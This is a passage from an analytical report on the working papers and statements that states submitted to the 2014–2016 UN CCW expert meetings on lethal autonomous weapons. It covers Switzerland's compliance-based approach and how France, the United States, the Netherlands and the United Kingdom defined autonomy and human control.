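# State working papers at the UN expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons, 2014–2016

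## The three expert meetings and the papers states submitted

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Between 2014 and 2016, governments met three times in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss whether such weapons needed new rules. Some governments put their views in texts that they sent before a meeting, read aloud or handed out there. None of these texts was binding, but the formal talks that began in 2017 and are still going on took their first agenda from the last of the three meetings.

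### The CCW and how it came to the subject

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The treaty had 123 parties in 2016. They decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. Governments that wanted more than the CCW could deliver have twice negotiated a separate treaty outside it, on landmines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008, as Wareham recalled in *Report on Activities* (2016).

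Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups that wants to ban these weapons, and prepared a report on each of the three meetings. Her assessments of how the meetings went should be read as an advocate's. Her accounts of who spoke and who submitted what draw on posted statements and notes taken at the meetings.

Governments first debated autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium that year. By the end of 2013, 44 states had spoken on the subject in UN forums, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015). In November, the CCW's parties agreed to discuss it. The essay *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016) credits France with initiating the first meeting.

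The CCW had one obvious precedent to offer. Its protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before armies had used it, and both the Holy See in 2014 and Costa Rica in 2016 cited that protocol as a model. Article 36's *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016) adds a point from the treaty's negotiating history. States had just adopted a rule that each of them must check its own new weapons, and they created the CCW partly because they saw that they would also need a place to ban or restrict weapons together. (Article 36 is a campaign group, which shares its name with that rule.)

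### The basic terms

States never agreed on a definition of LAWS in these years, and small differences in wording affect which weapons count. UN Geneva described them in 2015 as weapons that could identify and attack a target "without human supervision", while *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* uses "without human intervention". A gun that fires by itself while an operator watches with a hand on the stop button operates without intervention but under supervision, so it is an autonomous weapon under the second wording but not the first.

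Many delegations tried to avoid this problem by talking about *critical functions*, meaning selecting and attacking targets. *Autonomous weapons systems*, a paper on the Canadian Bar Association's website, defines selecting as searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking as using force against it, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. A weapon that only steers or refuels itself has no autonomy in its critical functions.

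*International humanitarian law* (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules come up repeatedly. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This check is called a *weapons review*, and each state carries out its own. One of the main disputes of 2016 was whether such reviews are enough for autonomous weapons.

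Many states and campaigners used the phrase *meaningful human control* for the role humans must keep in an attack. At the 2014 meeting, the group Article 36 proposed it as the focus of discussion and tied it to individual attacks, according to the group's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*. By Wareham's count, two-thirds of the states that spoke in the opening debate of 2015 referred to meaningful, effective or adequate human control. They did not all mean the same thing by these terms, and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment".

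### How the meetings worked

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 13–16 May | 13–17 April | 11–15 April |
| Chair | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel (France) | Michael Biontino (Germany) | Michael Biontino (Germany) |
| States attending | 87 | 90 | 94 |
| Invited experts | 18 | 30 | 34 |
| Result | Chair's report | Chair's report | Chair's report and agreed recommendations |

States outside the treaty could attend, and 12 of the 94 states that attended in 2016 had not ratified it. UN bodies, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaigners also spoke.

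All three meetings were informal, and Mines Action Canada wrote the week after the first that it was about information rather than decisions. The 2015 mandate, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reproduces, was hardly more ambitious. It provided for up to five days of discussion and a report by the chair "objectively reflecting the discussions held". In November 2015 the parties agreed that the 2016 meeting could also "agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" and send them to the treaty's Fifth Review Conference that December. This gave delegations a common text to negotiate for the first time.

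States made general statements on Monday morning, and thematic sessions filled the rest of the week. The chair invited an ambassador to preside over each session. Academics and other specialists spoke first, then delegations asked questions or read out prepared positions. According to UNODA's programme (2016), the topics that year were the state of autonomous technology, a working definition, international humanitarian law (which had all of Wednesday), human rights and ethics, and security.

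Progress was slow. *The International Discussion Continues* (Just Security, 2016), by two people who attended the third meeting, said that a colleague's account of the first meeting still summed up the third. Definitions, human control and accountability had been open questions in 2014 and remained so in 2016.

### What the documents were and what standing they had

Some weeks before the 2015 meeting, Biontino circulated a "food for thought" paper, an agenda with questions attached, which set out the issues the chair wanted covered. Biontino did the same in 2016. Meier (2015), in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, thanked Biontino for the 2015 paper on behalf of the US delegation.

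Biontino also invited states to send working papers in advance. A working paper gives the view of the state that submits it. Nobody votes on it or adopts it, and other delegations are free to ignore it. Its main advantage over a speech is that others can read it before they arrive and prepare a reply.

Statements are texts that a delegate reads out. They range from a few polite paragraphs to a detailed policy document, and some of the most substantial contributions of 2016 were statements. Delegations also handed out papers during a meeting, usually to support something they had just said.

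The chair's report summarizes the discussion. In 2016 Biontino built it from the oral summaries given each morning, presented a 16-page draft on the last afternoon and took comments from China, India, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. States did not adopt it. In December, the Review Conference only took note of the reports from all three years, which the chairs had "submitted under their own responsibility", according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). A sentence in a chair's report is therefore evidence that someone made a point at the meeting, but not that states agreed on it.

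Only the recommendations of April 2016 had the consent of every delegation.

### Who submitted what

Five states submitted working papers at Biontino's invitation in 2015: Austria, Chile, Cuba, Japan and Pakistan. Five did so in 2016: Canada, France, the Holy See, Japan and Switzerland. Wareham notes that the ICRC also submitted its first working paper in 2016. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2014) summarises national statements from the 2014 meeting. The Holy See presented its position that year in a speech on the opening day.

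Only Japan appears on both lists, and the change in submitting states shifted the balance of opinion in the papers. Cuba and Pakistan wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, and Chile, which had proposed a new CCW protocol in 2015, joined them in April 2016. Fourteen states were then calling for a ban, but the Holy See was the only one of them to submit a paper in 2016, along with four states that were not. The advance papers of 2016 therefore understate the support for a ban at that year's meeting.

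Germany, the Netherlands and the United States sent no papers ahead of the 2016 meeting, but they contributed a good deal at the meeting itself.

| Contributor, 2016 | Sent in advance | Read out or circulated at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Paper | Comments and questions in most sessions |
| France | Paper | Statements on definition and on IHL |
| Holy See | Paper | Arguments for a ban |
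| Japan | Paper | Comments on definition and on weapons reviews |
| Switzerland | Paper on a "compliance-based approach" | Statements, and a text on a working definition |
| ICRC | Paper | Statement on definition; presentation on weapons reviews |
| Germany | – | Paper on its weapons reviews |
| Netherlands | – | Statements on human control and on weapons reviews |
| United States | – | Statements on human judgment and on weapons reviews |
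| Belgium | – | Presentation on its weapons reviews |
| United Kingdom | – | Three-page statement with its own definition |

UNODA's online document list for the 2016 meeting does not separate these categories. It lists Poland, Ireland and the United Kingdom alongside Canada and Japan, and mixes all of them with the experts, so a state's appearance on the list does not show that it submitted a working paper.

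### Canada, Japan and the Holy See

Canada told the 2016 meeting that it "does not believe a ban is the best approach now". It thought the new and possibly troubling aspect of LAWS was how people and machines would interact, and it asked what level of risk would be acceptable. It called legal reviews of weapons "extremely important" and used them to argue for the Swiss approach. Canada also asked, as few others did, whether using such weapons might degrade the operator's dignity as well as the victim's.

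Japan had been asking for an agreed definition since at least November 2015, when it told the CCW's annual meeting that broader common ground "could help start a formalized approach". It submitted a working paper in April 2016, at the meeting according to The Diplomat (2019), but beforehand according to Wareham. In the paper, Japan proposed defining a lethal autonomous weapon as one that uses force against human beings and lacks meaningful human control in its critical functions, which Japan took to be identifying a target and deciding to attack. Japan also doubted that armed forces would want a fully autonomous system, since it might escape its commanders' control, and asked, "is there any necessity to develop such systems?"

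The Holy See made the longest ethical argument of the three. Its ambassador promised the 2015 meeting "a more substantial document" (Vatican Radio 2015), and the delegation issued it on 16 April, during the meeting. In the paper, the Holy See accepts that IHL is necessary but argues that it is not sufficient. In its view, applying distinction or proportionality requires someone to interpret both the rule and the situation. It calls this capacity for interpretation prudence, after Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, and holds that no programmer can reduce it to an algorithm. It also sees a problem with responsibility, because when an autonomous machine kills civilians, the authority that deployed it can always blame a bug, a design fault or a jammed signal.

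The Holy See proposed banning any weapon that is lethal and can escape effective human control, rather than autonomy as such. It said that this could include automatic weapons well short of LAWS. A weakness of the argument is that the paper defines an autonomous weapon as one able to adopt behaviour that its user has neither foreseen nor prescribed, which makes the loss of control true by definition. A government that thinks it can build a predictable autonomous weapon can therefore reply that its weapon falls outside the definition, without disputing the argument.

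The moral part of the case does not depend on that definition. The legal scholar Mauri argues that the moral unacceptability of autonomous killing may also have legal force through the Martens Clause. Under this long-standing provision of the law of war, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people where no treaty does. Delegations, including Russia's, gave the clause a good deal of attention in 2015.

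### From recommendations to formal talks

Biontino handed out a first draft of the recommendations on the Tuesday morning of the 2016 meeting, saying that it drew on the previous year's discussions and on Monday's. Papers sent in advance could therefore inform the first draft, but the legal texts that delegations circulated on Wednesday could inform only the later ones. Three rounds of informal, off-the-record consultations followed, with campaigners in the room, and states accepted the fourth draft shortly before 6 p.m. on Friday. China said it was not satisfied but could live with the text. Russia called the recommendations "informal" and more formal discussions "premature".

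They had cautiously agreed that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW's usual formal body for working on a new subject, open to all states. The group would identify the characteristics of LAWS, work towards a definition, and consider how international law applied. Many states wanted it to meet for about six weeks over two years, but the text did not set a length. Roele reported in *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (2016) that support for a GGE was again widespread at a preparatory meeting that ended on 2 September.

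In December the Review Conference created the group, gave it ten days of meetings in 2017, named Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair, and asked it to follow the April recommendations. The first session depended on the parties meeting the financial conditions by March. The group did not meet until 13 November 2017, the date set for its second session.

The GGE now has a draft, the "rolling text", but no mandate to turn it into a treaty. The *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons* calls the draft the most developed framework yet produced. By the midpoint of the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, 98 states had backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia refused the word "negotiate", and states settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", Løvold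 (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Drafting will continue until 2028, and the conference left it to the GGE to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

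## Switzerland's 2016 paper on a compliance-based approach

Switzerland's working paper for the April 2016 meeting, *Towards a "compliance-based" approach to LAWS*, proposed asking first what existing law requires of those who use force, and whether they could still meet those requirements if a machine did part of the work. Other delegations were arguing about whether to ban autonomous weapons and how much control people should keep over them.

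Switzerland submitted a second paper with almost the same title in November 2017, when the GGE first met. When press outlets such as Swissinfo describe Swiss policy, they usually mean the 2017 paper. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it as working paper 9, alongside a joint Dutch-Swiss paper on weapons reviews.

| Date | Swiss text | Form |
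|---|---|---|
| Before 11 April 2016 | *Towards a "compliance-based" approach to LAWS* | Working paper for the third expert meeting |
| 12–13 April 2016 | *A purpose-oriented working definition for autonomous weapons systems* | Text delivered during that meeting |
| November 2017 | *A "compliance-based" approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* | Working paper for the GGE |

### What the law requires of an attack

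According to Acheson (2016), in *Laws for LAWS*, Switzerland's 2016 paper named three bodies of law. International humanitarian law and human rights law govern how states develop and use autonomous weapons, and international criminal law governs the responsibility of individuals who break those rules. Ray Acheson, who favoured a ban, was writing for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

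In an armed conflict, most of the relevant rules come from IHL. Its rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution apply at several points in an attack, even after it has begun. For example, the attacker must call off the attack if a bus full of civilians drives into the area. Armed forces call the whole sequence, from finding a target to assessing the damage, the *targeting cycle*.

Some of these steps look easier to automate than others. Software may recognise a tank by its shape or heat, but judging proportionality is harder, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, and the value of destroying a particular tank depends on the commander's aims at the time.

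Switzerland's main finding was that, given "the current state of robotics and artificial intelligence", it was difficult to conceive of an autonomous weapon "reliably operating in full compliance with all the obligations" of international humanitarian law with no human control over the use of force. Acheson quotes Switzerland's sentence in full.

This is a strong statement from a government that opposed a ban, but it is carefully limited. It concerns the technology of 2016. It also covers only weapons without *any* human control, so it does not settle how much control is enough or when a person must exercise it. For example, a commander might choose an area and a two-hour period within which the weapon picks its own targets. Because the commander has some control, a reader could accept the Swiss sentence and still think the attack lawful.

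### The working definition

In the paper, Switzerland described LAWS as weapons systems able to carry out "tasks governed by IHL in partial or full replacement of a human" during the use of force, particularly in the targeting cycle. Each part of this wording differed from other delegations' proposals.

The Swiss definition refers to tasks, while many others referred to human control. For example, Richard Moyes of the group Article 36 proposed that week to define LAWS as weapons with elements of autonomy that operate "without meaningful human control". Under this definition, a delegation has to know what meaningful control is before it can say which weapons it is discussing, and Russia asked at the same meeting what the phrase meant. The Swiss wording lets delegations postpone that question. They can first list the tasks that IHL regulates and see which of them a given machine performs, then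 ask what the people around it still need to do.

The list of tasks also goes beyond the two critical functions of selecting and attacking targets to include estimating civilian harm and deciding to break off an attack. A weapon that only steers itself would probably still fall outside the definition, because steering does not replace any judgment that IHL requires.

Switzerland also left lethality out of its definition. It asked on the opening day whether the word "lethal" was necessary, and explained the next day that the definition covered both lethal and non-lethal force because force "can also be used against property", as Wareham reports. This follows from its decision to start with IHL, whose rule of distinction protects civilian objects such as houses, schools and bridges as well as civilians.

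The words "partial or full" make the scope very wide. A system that finds and identifies targets but waits for an operator's approval replaces a human in part, so it falls within the scope. The United Kingdom wanted a narrower scope and, by Wareham's account, told the meeting to leave out the highly automated weapons that armed forces already had.

The Swiss definition leaves some cases unclear, such as the ordinary landmine, which replaces the person who would have decided to attack but assesses nothing. Switzerland also described LAWS more narrowly in its remarks in Geneva than in its paper. On the Tuesday it spoke of a machine that "makes targeting determination and fires without human interaction", and it joined the states that said LAWS did not yet exist. That claim is easier to defend for fully independent weapons than for everything that partly replaces a human.

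Switzerland intended this wide definition to set the scope of discussion. The definition would be a poor basis for a ban, and Switzerland said it was premature to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems. Some of the weapons it covered might turn out to be harmless and others unlawful.

The companion text, *A purpose-oriented working definition for autonomous weapons systems*, gives this idea its name. Wareham lists the text among Wednesday's contributions, but Switzerland had already used the phrase on Tuesday, when it urged states to seek a definition "that corresponds to where we are in this debate". The purpose in 2016 was to explore a subject, and a treaty that bans something needs a much more precise definition. The ICRC defended its own broad definition in similar terms. In its statement to the meeting, *Autonomous weapons*, the ICRC said that the definition was meant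 to promote understanding and frame discussion, and that its breadth let delegations learn from weapons already in service.

India complained that the proposed definitions were "self-serving" and that their sponsors wanted to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons. The Swiss definition is less open to this charge than most, because whether a weapon meets it does not determine whether the weapon is acceptable.

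### Was a ban premature?

Switzerland told the meeting that it was premature to adopt a ban. It argued roughly that existing law already forbids attacks that violate distinction, proportionality or precaution, whatever the weapon, and that states did not yet know which combinations of machine and human supervision would fail, so an early ban might cover the wrong systems. The Swiss government made this last point explicitly in 2017, when it warned that a ban might outlaw useful systems, according to foraus, a Swiss foreign-policy think tank.

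Switzerland's own finding about full compliance complicates this. If nobody could conceive of a weapon that obeyed IHL without human control, then a ban on weapons without human control would have forbidden nothing that a law-abiding army could use. Egypt made a related point on the first day, asking why it was difficult to ban these weapons before they existed if everyone agreed that they did not exist yet.

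Switzerland could reply that the finding was about current technology, while treaties last for decades and are hard to amend. It could also reply that states disagreed on the phrase "without human control", so nobody could say what such a ban would cover. The United Kingdom similarly argued that "it is too soon to ban something we cannot define". But the lawyer Gro Nystuen, an invited expert, told the same session that states usually settle the definition of a weapon at the end of treaty negotiations, which suggests that the lack of a definition is no reason to put off negotiating.

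The first reply is a good argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a moratorium, which states could lift once the technology improved. A finding that no machine can yet comply seems to be a reason for a temporary prohibition. Sierra Leone said that week that a moratorium "makes a lot of sense".

The Swiss argument also tends to obscure a drawback of waiting, which is that armies have reasons to defend a weapon once they have bought it and trained with it. The ICRC (2026) has since argued that some of the most effective weapons bans came before the weapons were widely developed and used, citing the 1868 declaration on exploding bullets and the protocol on blinding lasers. Switzerland had the stronger argument about definitions in 2016, but it did not show that states had to clarify the law before negotiating limits, and they could have done both at once.

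### How other delegations received it

New Zealand endorsed the call for "compliance-based approaches" in the opening debate. In a statement the next day, it said it was studying the definition and insisted that humans must keep control over critical functions. It evidently saw no conflict between the two. Canada based its support on weapons reviews, which fit the approach because they already test compliance with the law. Switzerland said it was reviewing its own procedure.

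Ireland saw merit in the Swiss definition. It suggested starting with autonomous weapons in general and then treating lethal or fully autonomous ones as subsets, which is close to the Swiss approach. Russia declined to offer a definition of its own but called Switzerland's "interesting" and recommended that the meeting consider it.

Russia's interest did not amount to agreement, and by Friday it was describing the positions at the meeting as "divergent and conflicting". The Swiss definition may have appealed to Russia partly because it drew no line between permitted and forbidden weapons and so committed Russia to nothing.

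Acheson, a campaigner, cited the paper's sentence about full compliance as a sign that Switzerland "seems to agree" that battlefield weapons need human control, and placed it alongside the campaign's demand for meaningful human control over target selection and each individual attack. It is fair to read the sentence as support for human control, but Switzerland said nothing there about each individual attack. Their reasons also differed, because the Swiss objection would disappear if engineers built a machine that reliably obeyed IHL, whereas Acheson held that handing decisions over life and death to a machine would be wrong in itself.

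### Accountability and ethics

Critics doubted that existing law could do everything Switzerland expected of it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Wednesday session that autonomous weapons could create an "accountability gap". Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Docherty argued that if a robot does something unforeseeable, its commander could not have known beforehand and has nobody to punish afterwards. Operators, programmers and manufacturers would usually escape liability too.

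Neha Jain, a criminal lawyer at the University of Minnesota, added that criminal liability depends on control at the time of the act. A commander who launched the weapon hours earlier may no longer have control of it.

*Switzerland’s dangerous neutrality on «Killer Robots»*, an article by the think tank foraus, makes a similar objection to the 2017 paper. It argues that IHL was written when artificial intelligence was science fiction, and that the law does not provide for a "killer robot gone rogue" that commits war crimes. As stated, the objection conflates whether the attack was unlawful with who is criminally responsible for it. Switzerland has a good answer to the first question. The rules bind the state that fights, whatever equipment it uses, and in a later voluntary report on its compliance with IHL, reproduced in the ICRC's online casebook, Switzerland said there was no doubt that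 IHL applies to new weapons. That answer does not settle who is criminally responsible.

Switzerland answered that second question by pointing to international criminal law, the third body of law in its paper. At the meeting, the United Kingdom said that the commander who deploys the weapon is responsible, as with any other weapon. Roberta Arnold, an invited expert, argued that courts could hold a programmer or operator "in the loop" accountable for misuse. Robin Geiss of the University of Glasgow was more cautious in a talk titled *Autonomous weapons systems*. Geiss accepted that accountability usually depends on control or foreseeability and that greater autonomy reduces both, but argued that the state would still be responsible for unlawful use by its forces even if no individual was.

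State responsibility closes part of the accountability gap because victims could have a claim against a government, but it does not put any individual on trial. The dispute was still unresolved when the GGE met in November 2017. ICT4Peace's *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (2025) reports both sides.

The Swiss approach was less useful on ethics. The Holy See and many campaigners believed that an attack could be lawful and still morally unacceptable, and a test of legal compliance cannot identify such an attack. Switzerland did not deny that such cases might exist, but it left them for later by declining to draw a line in 2016.

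### What reached the chair's report and the recommendations

Biontino presented the chair's report to the CCW's preparatory meeting on 1 September 2016. According to Roele, the report noted that some states wanted a prohibition and others a moratorium, and that all such proposals needed a working definition, which would require further exchanges of information and flexibility from all parties. Switzerland had also wanted a working definition, but for discussion, whereas the presentation made it a precondition for regulation.

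The April recommendations overlap with the Swiss paper on the working definition and compliance with IHL, but Switzerland should not be credited with either. Ten countries gave detailed statements on definition that week, and the programme already devoted a full day to compliance with IHL. The distinctive parts of the Swiss paper had little influence. States kept "lethal" in the name of the subject, and their compromise phrase, "appropriate human involvement", came from the argument about control that Switzerland had tried to set aside.

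### Swiss policy after 2016

Switzerland told the UN General Assembly in 2016 that it would support a formal group of experts. In March 2017, a motion in the Swiss parliament called on the government to go further and work for an international ban on weapons that make life-and-death decisions fully autonomously (English text in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2017). The motion exempted remotely piloted drones and vehicles that can navigate but not fire by themselves. The Federal Council, the Swiss government, rejected calls for a ban that year. Swissinfo reported that the Council had "reservations" and wanted first to clarify which degrees of autonomy were desirable, acceptable and unacceptable.

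In its 2017 working paper, Switzerland again insisted that states must develop and use such weapons in compliance with existing international law, and with IHL in particular during armed conflict. The paper's title now referred to "Autonomous Weapon Systems", without the word "lethal". During the GGE's November session, the foreign ministry also co-organised an event with the Geneva Academy on the existing rules that apply. In March 2019, Switzerland still considered a legally non-binding political declaration "the most promising way forward".

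Switzerland's position had changed by March 2022, when it introduced a paper at the GGE on behalf of 23 states (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2022). The group included New Zealand, Ireland, and four states that had called for a ban in 2016 (Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Mexico). It proposed limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration and area of its operation, and it called weapons reviews "not sufficient". These limits would constrain the commander with the two-hour window, whose case the 2016 paper had left open.

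In December 2023 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, in resolution 78/241, to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. Switzerland was one of the resolution's lead sponsors. In its reply, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2024) supported a "two-tier approach", under which an international instrument would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The first tier is meant above all to prevent the emergence of systems that would not comply with international law. Switzerland thus kept compliance with international law as its standard, but was now willing to use it to draw the line it had called premature in 2016.

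In 2024, Switzerland told the GGE that its Federal Department of Foreign Affairs regarded the rolling text as "a very useful vehicle". It said the group should finish as quickly as its mandate required, with the elements of an instrument ready by 2026 at the latest. In a 2025 submission on military AI more broadly, Switzerland asked for systems that are reliable and explainable and allow human intervention, with legal and ethical checks from design to decommissioning.

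According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' current page, *Conventional weapons*, Switzerland still takes compliance with IHL as its starting point, but now also seeks, within the CCW, prohibitions on certain autonomous weapons. The department is supporting work on standard test protocols to check whether a weapon conforms to international law.

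## How France, the United States and the Netherlands described autonomy and human control

Campaigners and many states wanted "meaningful human control" to be the test of an acceptable weapon. Switzerland had tried to set the argument about human control aside, but France rejected the test, the United States proposed different wording, and the Netherlands adopted the test as national policy.

Delegations also disagreed in 2016 about whether they needed a definition of LAWS. China said that "first, we must know what autonomy means", while Canada saw no use in debating autonomy out of context. The delegations eventually accepted a provisional working definition, according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, whose author attended the meeting.

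### France: a weapon out of its commander's reach

France chaired the first meeting in 2014 and at that time thought it premature to define LAWS. By April 2016 it wanted states to work towards "a common characterization", though it did not make this a condition for further talks. It set out its own version in a paper, *Characterization of a LAWS*, and in a statement on the Tuesday of the meeting. For France, a LAWS is a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

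- It moves by itself on land, at sea or in the air.
- It selects a target and fires lethal munitions without anyone intervening or approving.
- It adapts to an environment that nobody can fully predict, and can learn, so its own behaviour is not entirely predictable either.
- It has no link of communication or control with the chain of command.

A weapon must meet all of these conditions to count as a LAWS, so the definition excludes every weapon armies already had. France wrote in its paper that remotely operated and supervised weapons "should not be regarded as LAWS" because a human operator is still involved (quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control*, 2021). The definition also excludes automatic weapons because they react to preset triggers and do not adapt. Didier Danet, an invited expert, had presented a similar test to the meeting the day before, based on mobility, the ability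 to target and fire, and total autonomy.

France said that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist and doubted that they ever would. It argued that commanders need to know what their weapons are doing and be able to redirect them, so total autonomy conflicts with the "need of situation awareness and operational control". It also argued that weapons that learn in the field become harder to predict, and that armies have little use for weapons they cannot predict.

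This is a plausible account of what armies want, but it makes the definition less useful. If no army would want a weapon that fits it, there is little for the CCW to regulate. The French definition leaves out a harder case, a weapon that armies might well want, which keeps a radio link to its operator but chooses its own targets most of the time. It is also unclear how the definition applies when an enemy jams the link, since the weapon then has no contact with its commander even though it was designed to have it.

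France objected to "meaningful human control" because it found the phrase vague and because it thought a weapon under such control would not be autonomous. The second objection depends on France's definition of autonomy. A delegation that calls a weapon autonomous because it selects and attacks targets can ask how much control people keep over it without contradicting itself.

France expected people to make important decisions before such a weapon was launched. Commanders would still judge whether civilians were likely to be present, what military advantage they expected, and what the weapon could and could not do in that environment. Merel Ekelhof, another invited expert, told the meeting that weapons operate within a targeting process that gives people many opportunities to decide. Many supporters of human control would count those decisions as part of human control but ask whether decisions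 made before launch are enough.

France's 2016 definition covered only fully autonomous weapons, but its position had widened by 2021. *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) distinguished "fully" autonomous weapons from other lethal autonomous weapons, on the ground that autonomy would enter weapons gradually. The paper still limited future rules to lethal autonomous weapons, leaving out remotely piloted, automated and non-lethal systems.

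### The United States: appropriate levels of human judgment

The United States did not propose a definition of LAWS at these meetings and said in 2016 that none was needed yet. Meier, who read the US opening statements in 2015 and 2016, said in 2015 that the talks did not cover remotely piloted aircraft or other existing weapons, because the mandate referred to "emerging technologies". In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) also excluded homing torpedoes and the Patriot and Aegis systems, which shoot down aircraft and missiles.

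US policy came from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012. According to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, no other country had a written policy on autonomous weapons at the time of the 2016 meeting. Meier told both meetings that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of LAWS. The directive requires senior officials to review a weapon that uses autonomy in a new way before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. Engineers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it.

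Much of the directive is about preventing "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that the operators did not intend to hit. Examples include an accidental strike on civilians and a strike on an authorised target after the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. The weapon must therefore complete its attack within the time its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions.

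Egypt saw a contradiction in governments having policies on weapons they said did not exist. The United States had a reasonable answer, since its directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, many of which were already in service.

In its best-known sentence, the directive requires that these weapons be designed to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US delegation explained the phrase in a three-page statement on the Tuesday afternoon. The U.S. Delegation's *CCW Treaty* page describes the statement as explaining what the phrase means and which policies make such judgment possible. The United States argued its position at greater length in a working paper for the GGE, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018).

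According to the 2018 paper, the appropriate level of human involvement can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and between the functions of a single weapon, and it can be very low. A ship's defensive gun can hit an incoming missile much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so the United States considers less human involvement more appropriate for such guns.

The United States resisted the term "meaningful human control" for several reasons. Meier called it subjective. He also said that the relationship between people and machines extends throughout a weapon's development and use, whereas discussions of control tend to focus on the moment of firing. In 2018 the United States added that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike a computer recommends has control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. It argued that taking control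 away from a person can better carry out that person's intentions, as when a US Air Force system briefly takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It pointed out, too, that IHL protects civilians and does not treat control as an end in itself.

The button example is good, but it mainly counters a crude idea of control. Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, traced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the group Article 36. Moyes told the meeting that such control needs predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the objective and the context, timely human judgment and action, and a framework for accountability. The person in the button example would not meet these requirements either.

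The main disagreement was over who sets the minimum level of human control. Meaningful human control was meant as a common requirement for every attack, while the US wording lets each state decide what is appropriate for its own weapons. The complaint of subjectivity applies to both phrases, because "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful". *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* makes this point even though its author is sceptical of a ban.

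The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes how Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza, and how operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. The article uses this case to question the US position, since oversight under flexible standards can become nominal when there are too many targets. But the case also supports the American point about buttons, because a person approved each strike, which would have satisfied a rule that required only human approval.

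The Pentagon updated the directive in 2023 but kept the sentence about appropriate levels of human judgment, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted. In March 2026 the US delegation again rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

### The Netherlands: control without a moratorium

The Netherlands announced a new policy in the opening debate of the 2016 meeting. It would not support deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control, but it could not support a moratorium either. It promised to review the policy in five years.

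The Netherlands could consistently require meaningful human control and oppose a moratorium. Its requirement applied to deployment and left room for research, whereas a moratorium would have stopped work on weapons that might meet the requirement. The Netherlands also thought that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient. However, a national policy does not restrain other states, and the Netherlands did not settle how much control counts as meaningful.

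On the Tuesday, the Dutch delegation described LAWS as weapons that select and engage targets "without any human involvement or control", and said they did not exist. This definition is narrower than Dutch policy, which also rules out deploying weapons whose operators have a little control, but not enough to be meaningful. The Dutch could therefore define LAWS narrowly without exempting every other weapon from scrutiny.

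Two official advisory bodies, one on foreign affairs and one on international law, carried out the review in 2021. They recommended an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and international rules for partially autonomous ones.

### A ship's gun under four definitions

The United Kingdom's definition was the most demanding. Its statement described a machine that understands "higher level intent", grasps what a commander wants "and perhaps more importantly why", and decides for itself whether to act or abort. It would do so without human oversight, "although a human may still be present". British policy distinguished such machines from *automated* weapons, which follow predefined rules and so produce predictable results. The United Kingdom thought that LAWS did not exist and might never.

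The Phalanx, a gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, illustrates the practical effect of these differences. Once the crew switch it to automatic, its radar finds and tracks fast incoming objects, its computer works out which are threats, and it opens fire. The crew can switch it off, but they may have only seconds to do so. The answers in this table are this report's own application of the four definitions, and no government gave them at the meeting.

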